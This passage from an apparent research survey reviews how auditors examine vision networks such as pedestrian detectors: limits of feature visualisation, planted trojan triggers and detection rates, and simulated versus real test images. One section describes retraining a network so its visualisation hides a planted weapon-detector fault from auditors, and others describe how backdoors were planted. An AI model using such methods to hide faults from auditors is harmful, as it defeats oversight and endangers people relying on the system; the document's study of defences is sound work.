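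The proof uses two detectors whose scores depend only on the fraction of a pedestrian that is visible. Both give a score of 0 when nothing is visible and 1 when the whole person is. The first detector's score stays at 0 until half the person is visible, then rises steadily to 1. The second detector's score rises steadily to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. For a half-hidden pedestrian, the first therefore gives 0 and the second gives 1. The auditor has the same information about both detectors, so any rule for predicting this score must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. An auditor therefore can't use an optimised image of a fully visible person to tell whether a detector finds or misses half-hidden people.

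There are exceptions, but they are narrow:

- If the function is constant, or is a straight line in one variable, the two extreme points determine it completely.
- If the auditor knows that the score changes slowly enough from one image to the next, it is possible to tell whether a new score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.
- If the function is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the theorem guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half.

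Even when a score is linear, an optimised image does not generally show how much the score depends on each of several inputs. Suppose the person pattern a and the crosswalk pattern b can each vary from 0 to 1. The scores 2a + 1.5b and 3.4a + 0.1b both reach a maximum of 3.5 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but only the first depends much on the crosswalk. In the earlier two-feature example, the optimised image (2, 1.5) matched the weights exactly because the score was linear, the inputs had no upper limit and the search used a simple penalty. Geirhos and colleagues agree that limits and penalties make a difference for linear functions, but a deep network is not linear.

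#### Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

One objection is that these are worst-case results, which show that a misleading network can exist but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions of a kind that training could easily produce, but they admit that nobody knows how often it does.

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) reply differently in *Prototype Generation*, arguing that test sets have the same weakness because two networks can agree on every image in a test set and differ on the next one. This is true, and a good reason not to demand certainty only from visualisations. But it doesn't show that visualisations are as informative as a test set, which at least consists of real images.

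The best evidence that optimised images are more informative about trained networks than the theorems suggest comes from studies with people. In the covered-photograph tests by Fel and colleagues and by Görgün and colleagues, optimised images often helped people predict which version of a photograph would score higher. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people can do better than chance at such tasks. But they point out that earlier studies asked people to choose between a photograph that activated a unit extremely strongly and one that activated it extremely weakly, and that photographs were a more useful guide than optimised images. An auditor of a pedestrian detector mostly needs to predict scores near the threshold, which is much harder.

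Simpler units may also be easier to understand. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People tended to find units with straighter paths easier to interpret (the correlation between change in direction and ease of interpretation was −0.36). A second measure, based on the whole path, showed no relationship, so the researchers treat the finding as preliminary.

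### A weapon detector that shows a penguin

An auditor who inspected the network's structure would probably notice the extra circuit or silent units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that someone can change a visualisation without adding anything to the network. Their method trains the network further to change its response to the unnatural images that a search passes through, so that the search ends at a picture the manipulator chose. The training also aims to keep the network's response to real photographs the same.

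Their main example is a weapon detector with a deliberate fault. The researchers labelled all the assault rifles in its training data as non-weapons, so the detector learned to ignore them. Inside the network is a feature that responds to assault rifles. Its visualisation originally showed a rifle. After the manipulation, it showed a penguin:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
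| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Feature's AUC for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature's AUC for penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of visualisation to the penguin picture | 0.60 | 0.88 |

After the manipulation, the feature still separated photographs of rifles from other photographs perfectly, but it also began to respond slightly to penguins.

Bareeva and colleagues describe how this could defeat an outside audit. The auditor splits the network's activations into features, uses a visualisation to decide what each one represents, and traces which features contribute to each output. In the original network, the auditor would discover the fault by seeing that a rifle feature pushes the output towards "non-weapon". In the manipulated network, a penguin feature appears to do this, which seems reasonable. A supplier could use the same approach to hide a pedestrian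 detector's reliance on crosswalks, but visualisations can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive.

The manipulation makes the network less accurate. When the researchers made ResNet-50's visualisation of "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The new visualisation had the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the target picture. Larger networks were generally easier to manipulate. Across 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

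*ProxPulse*, a related method from *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), also trains the network further. In a comparison by Bareeva and colleagues, it changed the wolf spider image less convincingly and reduced accuracy to 69.0% or lower.

#### Checking against photographs

As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real photographs that activate the feature most. The manipulation has to preserve the network's behaviour on photographs, so these top photographs should still show what the feature responds to. About 90 of the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature were the same before and after the manipulation, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 70 were the same, although a photograph of a Dalmatian ranked first after the manipulation.

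An auditor wouldn't have the original network for comparison, but could still notice that a "penguin" feature responds most strongly to photographs of rifles. This defence requires a collection that contains rifles, and Bareeva and colleagues warn that it may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of image. Some manipulators could also defeat it. Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have altered networks to change which photographs rank highest. Auditors are safest choosing their own test photographs and measuring the network's outputs on them, because a manipulator can't disguise those outputs without changing the network's behaviour.

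### Whether more natural images pass the check

A more practical reply to Geirhos and colleagues is that they tested an old way of making optimised images, the Fourier method from 2017. Later methods keep the images closer to photographs, and at least two have passed a version of the similarity check.

Tagade and Rumbelow, of the company Leap Laboratories, designed their optimisation method to show how a network treats real images. It adjusts pixels directly, penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies strong random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. They tested it on 11 classes with 100 photographs each. Averaged over all the layers of ResNet-18, the correlation with the class's typical activations was 0.54 for the optimised images, 0.50 for photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. The optimised images therefore score about 1.4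 on the scale that Geirhos and colleagues use, where 0 matches photographs of other classes and 1 matches photographs of the same class. The results for Inception-V1 were similar.

This shows that optimised images can pass the check, but the result is weaker than it looks. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of transformations on the class "goldfish" and kept the one that gave the highest similarity, so they tuned the method to the test. They also compared each image with the average activations of 100 photographs rather than with individual photographs. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual photographs, which probably favours an image made up of typical features.

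The check can also make small differences in the early and middle layers look large, because normalising divides by how much more similar photographs of the same class are than photographs of different classes. In their raw results, this gap is small through most of the network and widens only near the end.

*Feature Accentuation*, which starts from a photograph, also reports better-than-natural similarity, measured with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Its search penalises images whose activations in a chosen layer move away from those of the original photograph, so the method is partly designed to score well on this measure. When the researchers removed the penalty, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary visualisations.

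Like MACO's fixed magnitudes, the penalty may hide spurious features, as the researchers acknowledge. Optimisation can also add features that the network didn't detect in the original image. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, for example, bus-like features appeared. They recommend adding a map of which areas affected the original score, so that viewers don't mistake an added feature for one that was already there.

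Görgün and colleagues report a related comparison for VITAL in the layer just before the output. VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the photographs of each breed, while images from the Fourier method collapsed to a single point far from any photograph. This is encouraging, but it covers only one layer near the output, where even the older images did relatively well in the original check. VITAL also matches activations directly, so high similarity is to be expected in the layers it matches.

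Whether an optimised image produces natural activations is separate from whether it helps find faults. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered the contest to identify planted faults described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), stopped maximising the class score because doing so tended to hide the faults behind stronger natural features.

### Suggesting a cue and confirming it

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisations for exploratory work, in which an image suggests a hypothesis to test, but advise against treating the image itself as evidence for the hypothesis. They also recommend combining visualisations with other methods, including real photographs.

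Several hypotheses that came from optimised images have held up on photographs. One is the link that Neuhaus and colleagues found between bird feeders and "hummingbird". Tagade and Rumbelow give two more examples. Their optimised image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much weaker face. From this they made two predictions about ResNet-18:

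- The network would recognise academic gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. Using about 50 photographs from the internet for each group, they measured an accuracy of 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people.
- A face would make the network mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

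With groups of 50, a gap as large as the one in the first example would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the result is weak. The second example is more convincing, particularly because the errors went in the predicted direction. The two examples don't show how often such hypotheses are wrong, because the researchers report no others.

The unnatural activations matter much less in this kind of work. If an optimised image suggests that stripes raise the pedestrian score, and removing stripes from real photographs lowers it, the result from the photographs holds however the optimised image affected the middle layers. If the score doesn't change, the auditor has lost only the time spent editing and scoring photographs.

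A cue missing from the optimised image is more dangerous, because the auditor may never think to test it. A crosswalk might be missing because the network ignores crosswalks, because the search went to an extreme where they no longer matter, or because somebody tampered with the network. Auditors should therefore test obvious cues such as crosswalks on real photographs, even when they are absent from the optimised image.

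## How often people and programs find a fault that is known to be there

An auditor who finds no faults in a pedestrian detector may have missed them. The auditor can't rule this out for an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore plant faults by training a network to give a wrong answer when a chosen feature, called the trigger, appears in the image. They then check whether other people or programs can name the trigger. The share of planted faults that an audit identifies is its detection rate.

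### Twelve faults in one classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 classifier. They trained it for two more passes through the ImageNet photographs, after tampering with a small number of them. They used three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley face turns any photograph into "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
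| A style applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture turns "piggy bank" into "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object that is really in the photograph | A fork turns any photograph into "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each patch or style fault, the researchers altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For the object faults they changed only the labels, mislabelling about one image in 1,500 from photographs that already contained, for example, a fork. They suggest that these faults may be the most realistic, since an ordinary network similarly learns to associate forks with food. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

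The researchers then compared nine methods of synthesising images, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method started from the class that the fault leads to and produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own measure. One thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

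No single method helped people name more than half of the triggers. The Fourier method of feature visualisation, a popular technique from 2017, showed no clear benefit. Optimising images for inner units worked less well than optimising them for the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through many units together, and that images of single units show many features unrelated to the fault.

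None of the methods helped people find the style faults. This matters for driving because fog, rain and dusk also change a whole image instead of adding an object to it.

### What the better methods had in common

Four methods did best on average. One was a feature visualisation of the class score in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. It differed from the unsuccessful Fourier version mainly in how the program represents the image, so whether a fault is visible can depend on a technical choice unrelated to the network under study.

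The other three look for a patch that changes the network's answer:

1. An image generator draws a small patch.
2. The program pastes it into photographs of other things, at random positions.
3. It adjusts the generator so that the network more often gives the target class, such as "cicada".

One method adjusts the generator's internal activations to make a single patch, and another retrains the generator to produce many. The third, SNAFUE, goes on to search 265,457 pieces of natural images for the ones that activate the network most similarly to the synthetic patches. It tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that fool the network best.

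These methods probably did well because they search for patches that affect the network as the fault does. An image optimised for "cicada" can score highly just by showing a cicada, so the fork may never appear. A patch has to make the network classify a photograph of something else as a cicada, which is what the fork does. SNAFUE also discards natural patches that the network already associates with the target class.

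SNAFUE can still miss a fault when its collection includes the patch that triggers it. When Casper and colleagues added the four actual trigger patches, only two of them ranked in its top ten.

They also tried a case with some relation to driving, looking for patches that would make a smaller classifier mistake clothing, such as a trench coat, for something in traffic, such as a street sign. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people. The synthetic patches typically fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs. Only one of 1,000 natural patches did so, although 54% fooled it on at least one photograph. An auditor who had seen only the synthetic patches would have greatly overestimated the danger from real objects.

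People who saw images from all nine methods did best, though their margin over the best single method was not statistically significant. There is good reason to expect an advantage, because each method restricts its images in a different way and it was hard to predict which one would reveal a given fault.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 programs that highlight the parts of an image responsible for the network's answer. This task was easier because the images already contained a trigger patch, but most of the programs still struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the score, beat it consistently.

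### The 2024 competition

A year later, a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, reused the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method in the original survey had led people to the right answer 49% of the time. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the patch generator, set a new record. Across the survey and the competition, several methods had helped people identify all the patch and object faults, but the style faults remained unsolved.

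The network also contained four object faults that the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any means to identify them, and had no list of options:

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | found | found | found | found |
| TextCAVs | found | found | found | found |
| Prototype Generation | found | found | found | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | found | "basket" | found | found |
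| SNAFUE | found | "barrel" | "white dog" | "boxing gloves" |

The entrants got 15 of 20 right, so specialists with time to investigate can do far better than crowd workers looking at ten pictures. The faults were also fairly weak, with triggers that worked between 18% and 40% of the time. Four of the five entrants found the weakest trigger, the chair. One wrong answer was "boxing gloves" for the potted plant, which made the network output "punching bag". Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so the entrant had probably found an ordinary association instead of the planted one.

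*TextCAVs* (2024) describes a method that uses CLIP to translate a word, such as "carrot", into a direction in the network's activations, and then measures how much the class score changes in that direction. The method makes no images, and an auditor can test a new word as soon as they think of it. The automated version runs through a long list of words and picks out those that affect the faulty network but not a normal one.

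RFLA-Gen2 also compares the faulty network with a normal one, which an auditor of a driving system may not have. If all the available detectors were trained on street scenes with pedestrians on crosswalks, they may all rely on the stripes to detect pedestrians. Comparing them would then not reveal the fault.

### Programs that look for planted faults

Having normal networks for comparison does not guarantee that an auditor will find a fault. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether explanation methods could distinguish 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks from 12 normal ones. The methods could detect stark abnormalities, such as an unusually heavy reliance on shape, but mostly missed subtler ones, such as those caused by training on incomplete data. They also generally failed to identify the images that cause the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing a trigger.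 Real auditors rarely have a dozen normal networks for comparison, so the failures in this test are more informative than the successes.

The largest effort to automate the search was TrojAI, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts 27 TrojAI tasks over four years, including some on image classifiers and object detectors. In the early tasks, a program only had to decide whether a network contained a planted fault, without having to identify the trigger.

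*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a network's weights without running any images through it. It is fast, but works best on small networks and with a reference set of other networks. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that causes it, much like activation maximisation. It needs far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew.

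TrojAI also found that networks develop similar weaknesses without tampering. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods can help find them, which supports using planted faults as practice for finding spurious cues. But methods often failed when teams moved them from one kind of network to another, such as from images to language. A detection rate measured on classifiers may therefore not hold for a pedestrian detector, let alone an end-to-end driving network.

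### Whether optimised images tell people more than photographs do

In the planted-fault surveys, people had to name a trigger. Other experiments measured whether optimised images help people predict how strongly a unit will respond to a photograph. An auditor could instead look at the photographs that activate the unit most, which takes little effort.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people either images optimised for a unit or photographs that activated it strongly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Participants who were familiar with CNNs did no better than those who were not.

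Optimised images might still do better at showing which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with two copies of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues later used the same kind of task. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies, where guessing would give 50%.

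| Study | Optimised images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs | 82% | 92% | about 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67% | 67% | 60% |

In the covered-square task, people scored only seven percentage points higher with the optimised images than without any examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63% of the time. Participants in Görgün and colleagues' study scored far higher with the same Fourier method, but their version of the task was probably much easier, which may also partly explain their high scores with VITAL.

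All these tests used photographs with extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks and found that photographs helped more than optimised images for all nine. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by using test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. People who had seen optimised images fell close to chance, and those who had seen photographs also did much worse. Scores near a detection threshold may be far less extreme than the 99th percentile.

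These results are several years old and cover the Fourier method but not its successors. Optimised images may still be useful for audits, because the collection of photographs may not include a rare trigger.

### A flaw in the two-choice test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the two-photograph task. In the version that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used, participants see examples that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. If all the weak examples show corn, a participant can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

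To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the earlier study, the scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. The order reverses when these scores are compared with the new baselines, because the ResNet-50 gains 23 points and the transformer about 27.

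The eight-option survey may have a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues suspect that people sometimes chose correctly because meaningless noise happened to look most like the right option. They compared their results with the 12.5% expected from random guessing, not with a group that saw uninformative images, so the true baseline could be higher for some faults and lower for others.

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks without this shortcut. For each feature, participants see an optimised image, nine photographs and heatmaps of the relevant areas. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from an ordinary supervised vision transformer scored 86, while those from four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. The newer models'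 features also scored lower on the description task.

Confidence was a poor guide to performance, as participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of the six models tested. So an auditor who feels sure of what a feature means still needs to test that belief on images. Participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the study doesn't show how much the optimised image contributed.

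### Strong faults and old tools

As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, a planted fault is easier to find than most real ones because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. A smiley face that works as a trigger 96% of the time is easier to detect than a crosswalk that raises a score by 0.2. The search methods were also given the affected class and, for some faults, the only class of photograph on which the trigger works. An auditor looking for real faults has neither piece of information, although a driving detector has few classes to check.

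Planted faults are also conspicuous. A fork in an image optimised for "cicada" is obviously out of place, while a crosswalk under a pedestrian looks normal, so an auditor may see it without recognising it as a sign of a fault. But an auditor is much more likely to think of testing a crosswalk than a fork. Results on the 12 faults are therefore weak evidence of how often people would identify a plausible cue.

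All 12 faults also occur when something is added to the image, so the surveys provide no detection rate for faults that occur because something is missing, as when a detector fails to report a person who is away from a crosswalk.

However, the benchmark may understate how often known faults can be found today. Its methods predate VITAL, EnergyDPS and DEXTER, and the people taking the survey could not run their own experiments, as an agent such as SAIA can. But the networks under test have also changed, and Colin and colleagues' results suggest that the features of newer vision models may be harder for people to understand.

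When an audit relies on people looking at pictures and the cue is subtle, such as a crosswalk, the unusual strength of planted faults probably matters more than the age of the tools. It is hard to say which matters more for agents that test their own hypotheses, because they have not been tested on the same faults under the same conditions.

### How much a clean result should reassure

Even the 49% in the original survey overstates how many triggers people recognised, because it includes lucky guesses. If a share r recognised the trigger and the rest chose at random from eight options, then r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49, which gives r ≈ 42%.

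Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of pedestrian detectors have a certain fault, and that an audit finds it with probability d and never reports it in a sound detector. After a clean result, the probability that the fault is present is

0.2 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.2d)

The probability falls from 20% to about 13% if d = 42%, and to about 2% if d = 90%. If the method can't detect that kind of fault at all, as with the style triggers, d is zero and the probability stays at 20%, however carefully the auditor worked.

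Adding more methods helps less when they all miss the same faults. If three methods each found 42% of faults independently, together they would miss about 20% (0.58³). But if none of the three could detect a third of the faults, and each independently found 63% of the rest, each would still find 42% overall, but together they would miss about 37%. Adding similar methods could not bring that below 33%. To get lower, the auditor needs a different kind of test, such as driving recordings from fog and rain.

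The survey also can't show how often an audit raises a false alarm, because the right answer to every question was a planted trigger. An auditor who reports a fault in every network would have a perfect detection rate. A fair trial has to include networks without faults, as TrojAI's yes-or-no tasks did.

An auditor can measure the detection rate for a particular system by planting faults in some copies of the detector, mixing them with untouched copies, and giving them all to colleagues who don't know which is which. For the crosswalk, the planted fault should make the detector miss people when there are no stripes, more often in some copies than in others. If the colleagues find 12 of 12 planted faults, the true detection rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. If they find 30 of 30, the lower limit rises to about 90%. Both limits apply only to faults like the ones the auditor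 thought to plant.

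## Whether faults found in synthetic scenes appear in real scenes and in the driving

An auditor who finds a fault in generated street scenes can use it to predict a driving failure only if the network makes the same mistake on real camera images and the mistake changes how the vehicle drives. Most research on these two conditions uses networks that steer, find lanes or recognise stop signs, so the results apply to pedestrian detectors and crosswalks only by analogy.

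### Similar errors on real and simulated images

The simplest check is to compare a network's errors on real and simulated images. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues did this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) for three older networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn camera images into a steering angle. They generated 100 drives in a commercial simulator and matched 92 of them with stretches of a real recording that needed similar steering. They called a pair consistent if the network's average error differed by no more than 2.5° between the real and simulated drives.

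About 96% of the pairs were consistent for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but only 66% for Chauffeur. In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger on the simulated images, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to the texture of real images.

Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones in this kind of test. But the allowed difference of 2.5° is generous, because the networks' average errors on the real recording were about 0.9° to 1.4°. A network whose error tripled from 1° to 3° in simulation would still have counted as consistent.

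A network can also make equal errors on a photograph and its simulated copy while relying on different parts of each. For example, a pedestrian detector might give both images a score of 0.8 but rely on the person's outline in the photograph and on the crosswalk in the copy. An auditor who removed the crosswalk only from the copy would report a fault that doesn't occur in the photograph.

### Comparing the evidence behind the outputs

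In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) test whether networks use the same evidence in real and synthetic versions of a scene. They paired 96 camera frames from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, with the same views from Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-rendered copy of those drives. They then trained ten image generators to reproduce each rendered view from a colour-coded map of the objects in it, which gave 960 generated images to compare with the real frames.

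They ran all the images through three fixed networks. One outputs a steering value, another marks the area where the vehicle can drive, and the third marks lane lines. To find out which parts of an image an output depends on, their program makes a counterfactual image, a minimally edited version that changes the output:

1. Reduce the network's output to one number s(x), such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to a lane line.
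2. Change the pixels in small steps to move that number by 0.1, with penalties for large changes and for differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. Among the images that achieve at least 80% of the shift, choose the one closest to the original.
4. Record how much each pixel changed, and average the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells.

The search in step 2 minimises

(s(x′) − s(x) − δ)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

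where x is the original image, x′ is the edited one and δ is the intended shift of plus or minus 0.1. TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty used in activation maximisation, and w and λ set the weights of the two penalties.

The result is a map of the evidence, with the highest values where the smallest useful edit had to change the image most. The distance between two maps is the average squared difference between their cells. For example, suppose each map had only four cells, with values of 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0 for the real image and 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0 for the generated one. The distance would be (0.03² + 0.03²)/4 = 0.00045. Both maps contain the same total evidence, but most of it has moved from the first cell to the second.

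#### How well output agreement predicts evidence agreement

If networks produced matching outputs by using matching evidence, the pairs with the best output agreement would have the smallest distances between their maps. The rank correlation between output agreement and distance would then be strongly negative. Safaei and colleagues found only weak correlations:

| Network | Correlation | 95% interval |
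|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

For steering, the pairs with better output agreement had slightly larger differences in evidence. Three of the ten generators produced visibly poor copies, but leaving them out didn't strengthen the expected relationship. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, the correlations were all between −0.07 and −0.02. A standard measure of how similar two images look to people also poorly predicted whether the evidence matched.

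The researchers also counted cases in which a generated image looked good and gave a similar output but the evidence differed a lot. They found 426 among 2,880 combinations of image and network, or 14.8%. Because the cut-offs were relative, 13.5% would have met them even if appearance and output agreement had nothing to do with evidence. The share would have been far below 13.5% if a good match in appearance and output usually meant a good match in evidence.

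The outputs described as "similar" were also similar only in relative terms. On average, the drivable areas in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38 to 58%, depending on the generator. Agreement on lane lines averaged between 0.10 and 0.16, where a perfect match scores 1, and one example that the researchers present as high agreement scored 0.20. Because the outputs often differed so much, the study is less informative about simulated scenes that closely reproduce a network's output.

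Safaei and colleagues also grouped the evidence in the maps by type of object. Poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain had less influence in the generated images than in the real ones, so an audit that used only these generated images might understate a network's reliance on roadside objects. The researchers warn that the results for small objects are noisy, since a traffic light covers only a few cells of the grid.

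#### A control with a planted cue

A weak correlation could mean that the maps are too noisy to be useful. To test whether the maps respond to a known change in evidence, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For the first copy, the brightness of the patch gave the correct steering value and the road was uninformative. For the second, the patch was uninformative, so the network still had to use the road.

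They then took 60 new frames and set the patch to match the original network's steering. Both copies now agreed with the original equally well, so only the maps could show which one was using the patch. The first copy's map had 3.5 times as much of its total on the patch as expected by chance for an area that size, compared with 0.9 times for the original network and 0.7 times for the second copy. The first copy's map was also 2.1 times as far from the original network's map as the second copy's was.

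The maps can therefore reveal a change that output agreement misses, but they greatly understate it. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so 3.5 times chance is only about 17% of the map's total. The first copy relied almost entirely on the patch, and its output barely changed when the road did, yet about 83% of the map's total lay outside the patch. A detector that relies only partly on a crosswalk would probably produce a much weaker signal in its map.

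Safaei and colleagues couldn't build a similar control for the other two networks, but they repeated the comparison with a simpler map, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For the drivable-area network, the two methods largely agreed on which pairs had the largest differences in evidence, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was only 0.13 for the steering network and 0.11 for the lane-line network.

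This disagreement weakens the main result for steering and lane lines, because noise in the measured evidence pushes any correlation towards zero. The result for drivable area is more convincing, because two quite different methods gave similar measurements and these were still only weakly related to the output.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to single-camera images from this collection and make none about image sequences, planning or safety. They recommend treating a large difference in evidence as a reason to investigate or reject a simulated test, but not treating a small difference as proof that the test is valid. This is sensible, given how the planted patch was understated. The full comparison takes only about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

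Safaei and colleagues trained six generators to preserve the evidence and three others to preserve the outputs. None of the nine matched the evidence significantly better than the generator trained only to reproduce the rendered images.

### Why better-looking images may not be better tests

Image generators have become much more realistic since 2022, but that may not make synthetic audits more reliable. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that more realistic generators can be less useful for training classifiers. They used 13 publicly available text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 to generate training pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, then tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs. When prompted with only the class name, newer models tended to produce worse training data.

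A smaller test with object detectors showed the same decline. The table gives average precision on real images, as a percentage:

| Source of training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 3.1 |

One reason is that many newer models produce a narrow range of polished, typical pictures. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised these pictures fairly easily, but one trained on the generated pictures did badly on real photographs. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs made the pictures more varied and improved the results, but did little for texture and other fine detail.

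Training a network and auditing one are different tasks, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues didn't study road scenes. But a lack of variety could cause an audit to miss faults. If a generator usually draws pedestrians upright, well lit and in full view, a detector will find most of them, and the auditor will underestimate how many real people the detector misses, even if the pictures are made more realistic.

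Results from Adamkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that editing photographs with a generator can degrade fine detail. Many generators compress an image into a shorter code, then expand it. The researchers passed real photographs through this process without requesting any change, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, but for classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 38%.

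An editor that removes a crosswalk in this way may therefore also change the fine detail of the pedestrian. To measure this side effect, the auditor can pass the original photograph through the same editor without removing anything. If the pedestrian score drops from 0.72 to 0.68 in this control and to 0.55 when the editor removes the crosswalk, the crosswalk accounts for an estimated 0.13 of the total drop of 0.17.

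### Stop signs in simulation and on a test track

Another way to connect synthetic and real images is to look for the same failure pattern in both, as Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did with stop signs in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. The researchers, at the US standards institute NIST, ran five detectors in the CARLA driving simulator as a vehicle approached a sign at 30 miles per hour. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four conditions for the view of the sign, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios covered more severe weather and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs.

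They calculated that the vehicle would need about 25.6 metres to stop on a dry road, and required the detectors' average score to reach 0.75 by that distance. Many scenarios met this requirement. Fog and low light caused the largest problems among the weather conditions, but an obstruction alone could cause a scenario to fail. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the average score was almost zero at 25.6 metres and didn't stay above 0.75 until the vehicle was less than 13.6 metres away.

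The researchers then made two runs with a real car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. In the run at 25 miles per hour, the average score stayed close to zero until the car was within its calculated stopping distance of about 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only shortly before 13 metres. In the run at 10 miles per hour, the detectors found the sign at about 28 metres. The score then fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, before recovering at about 7 metres.

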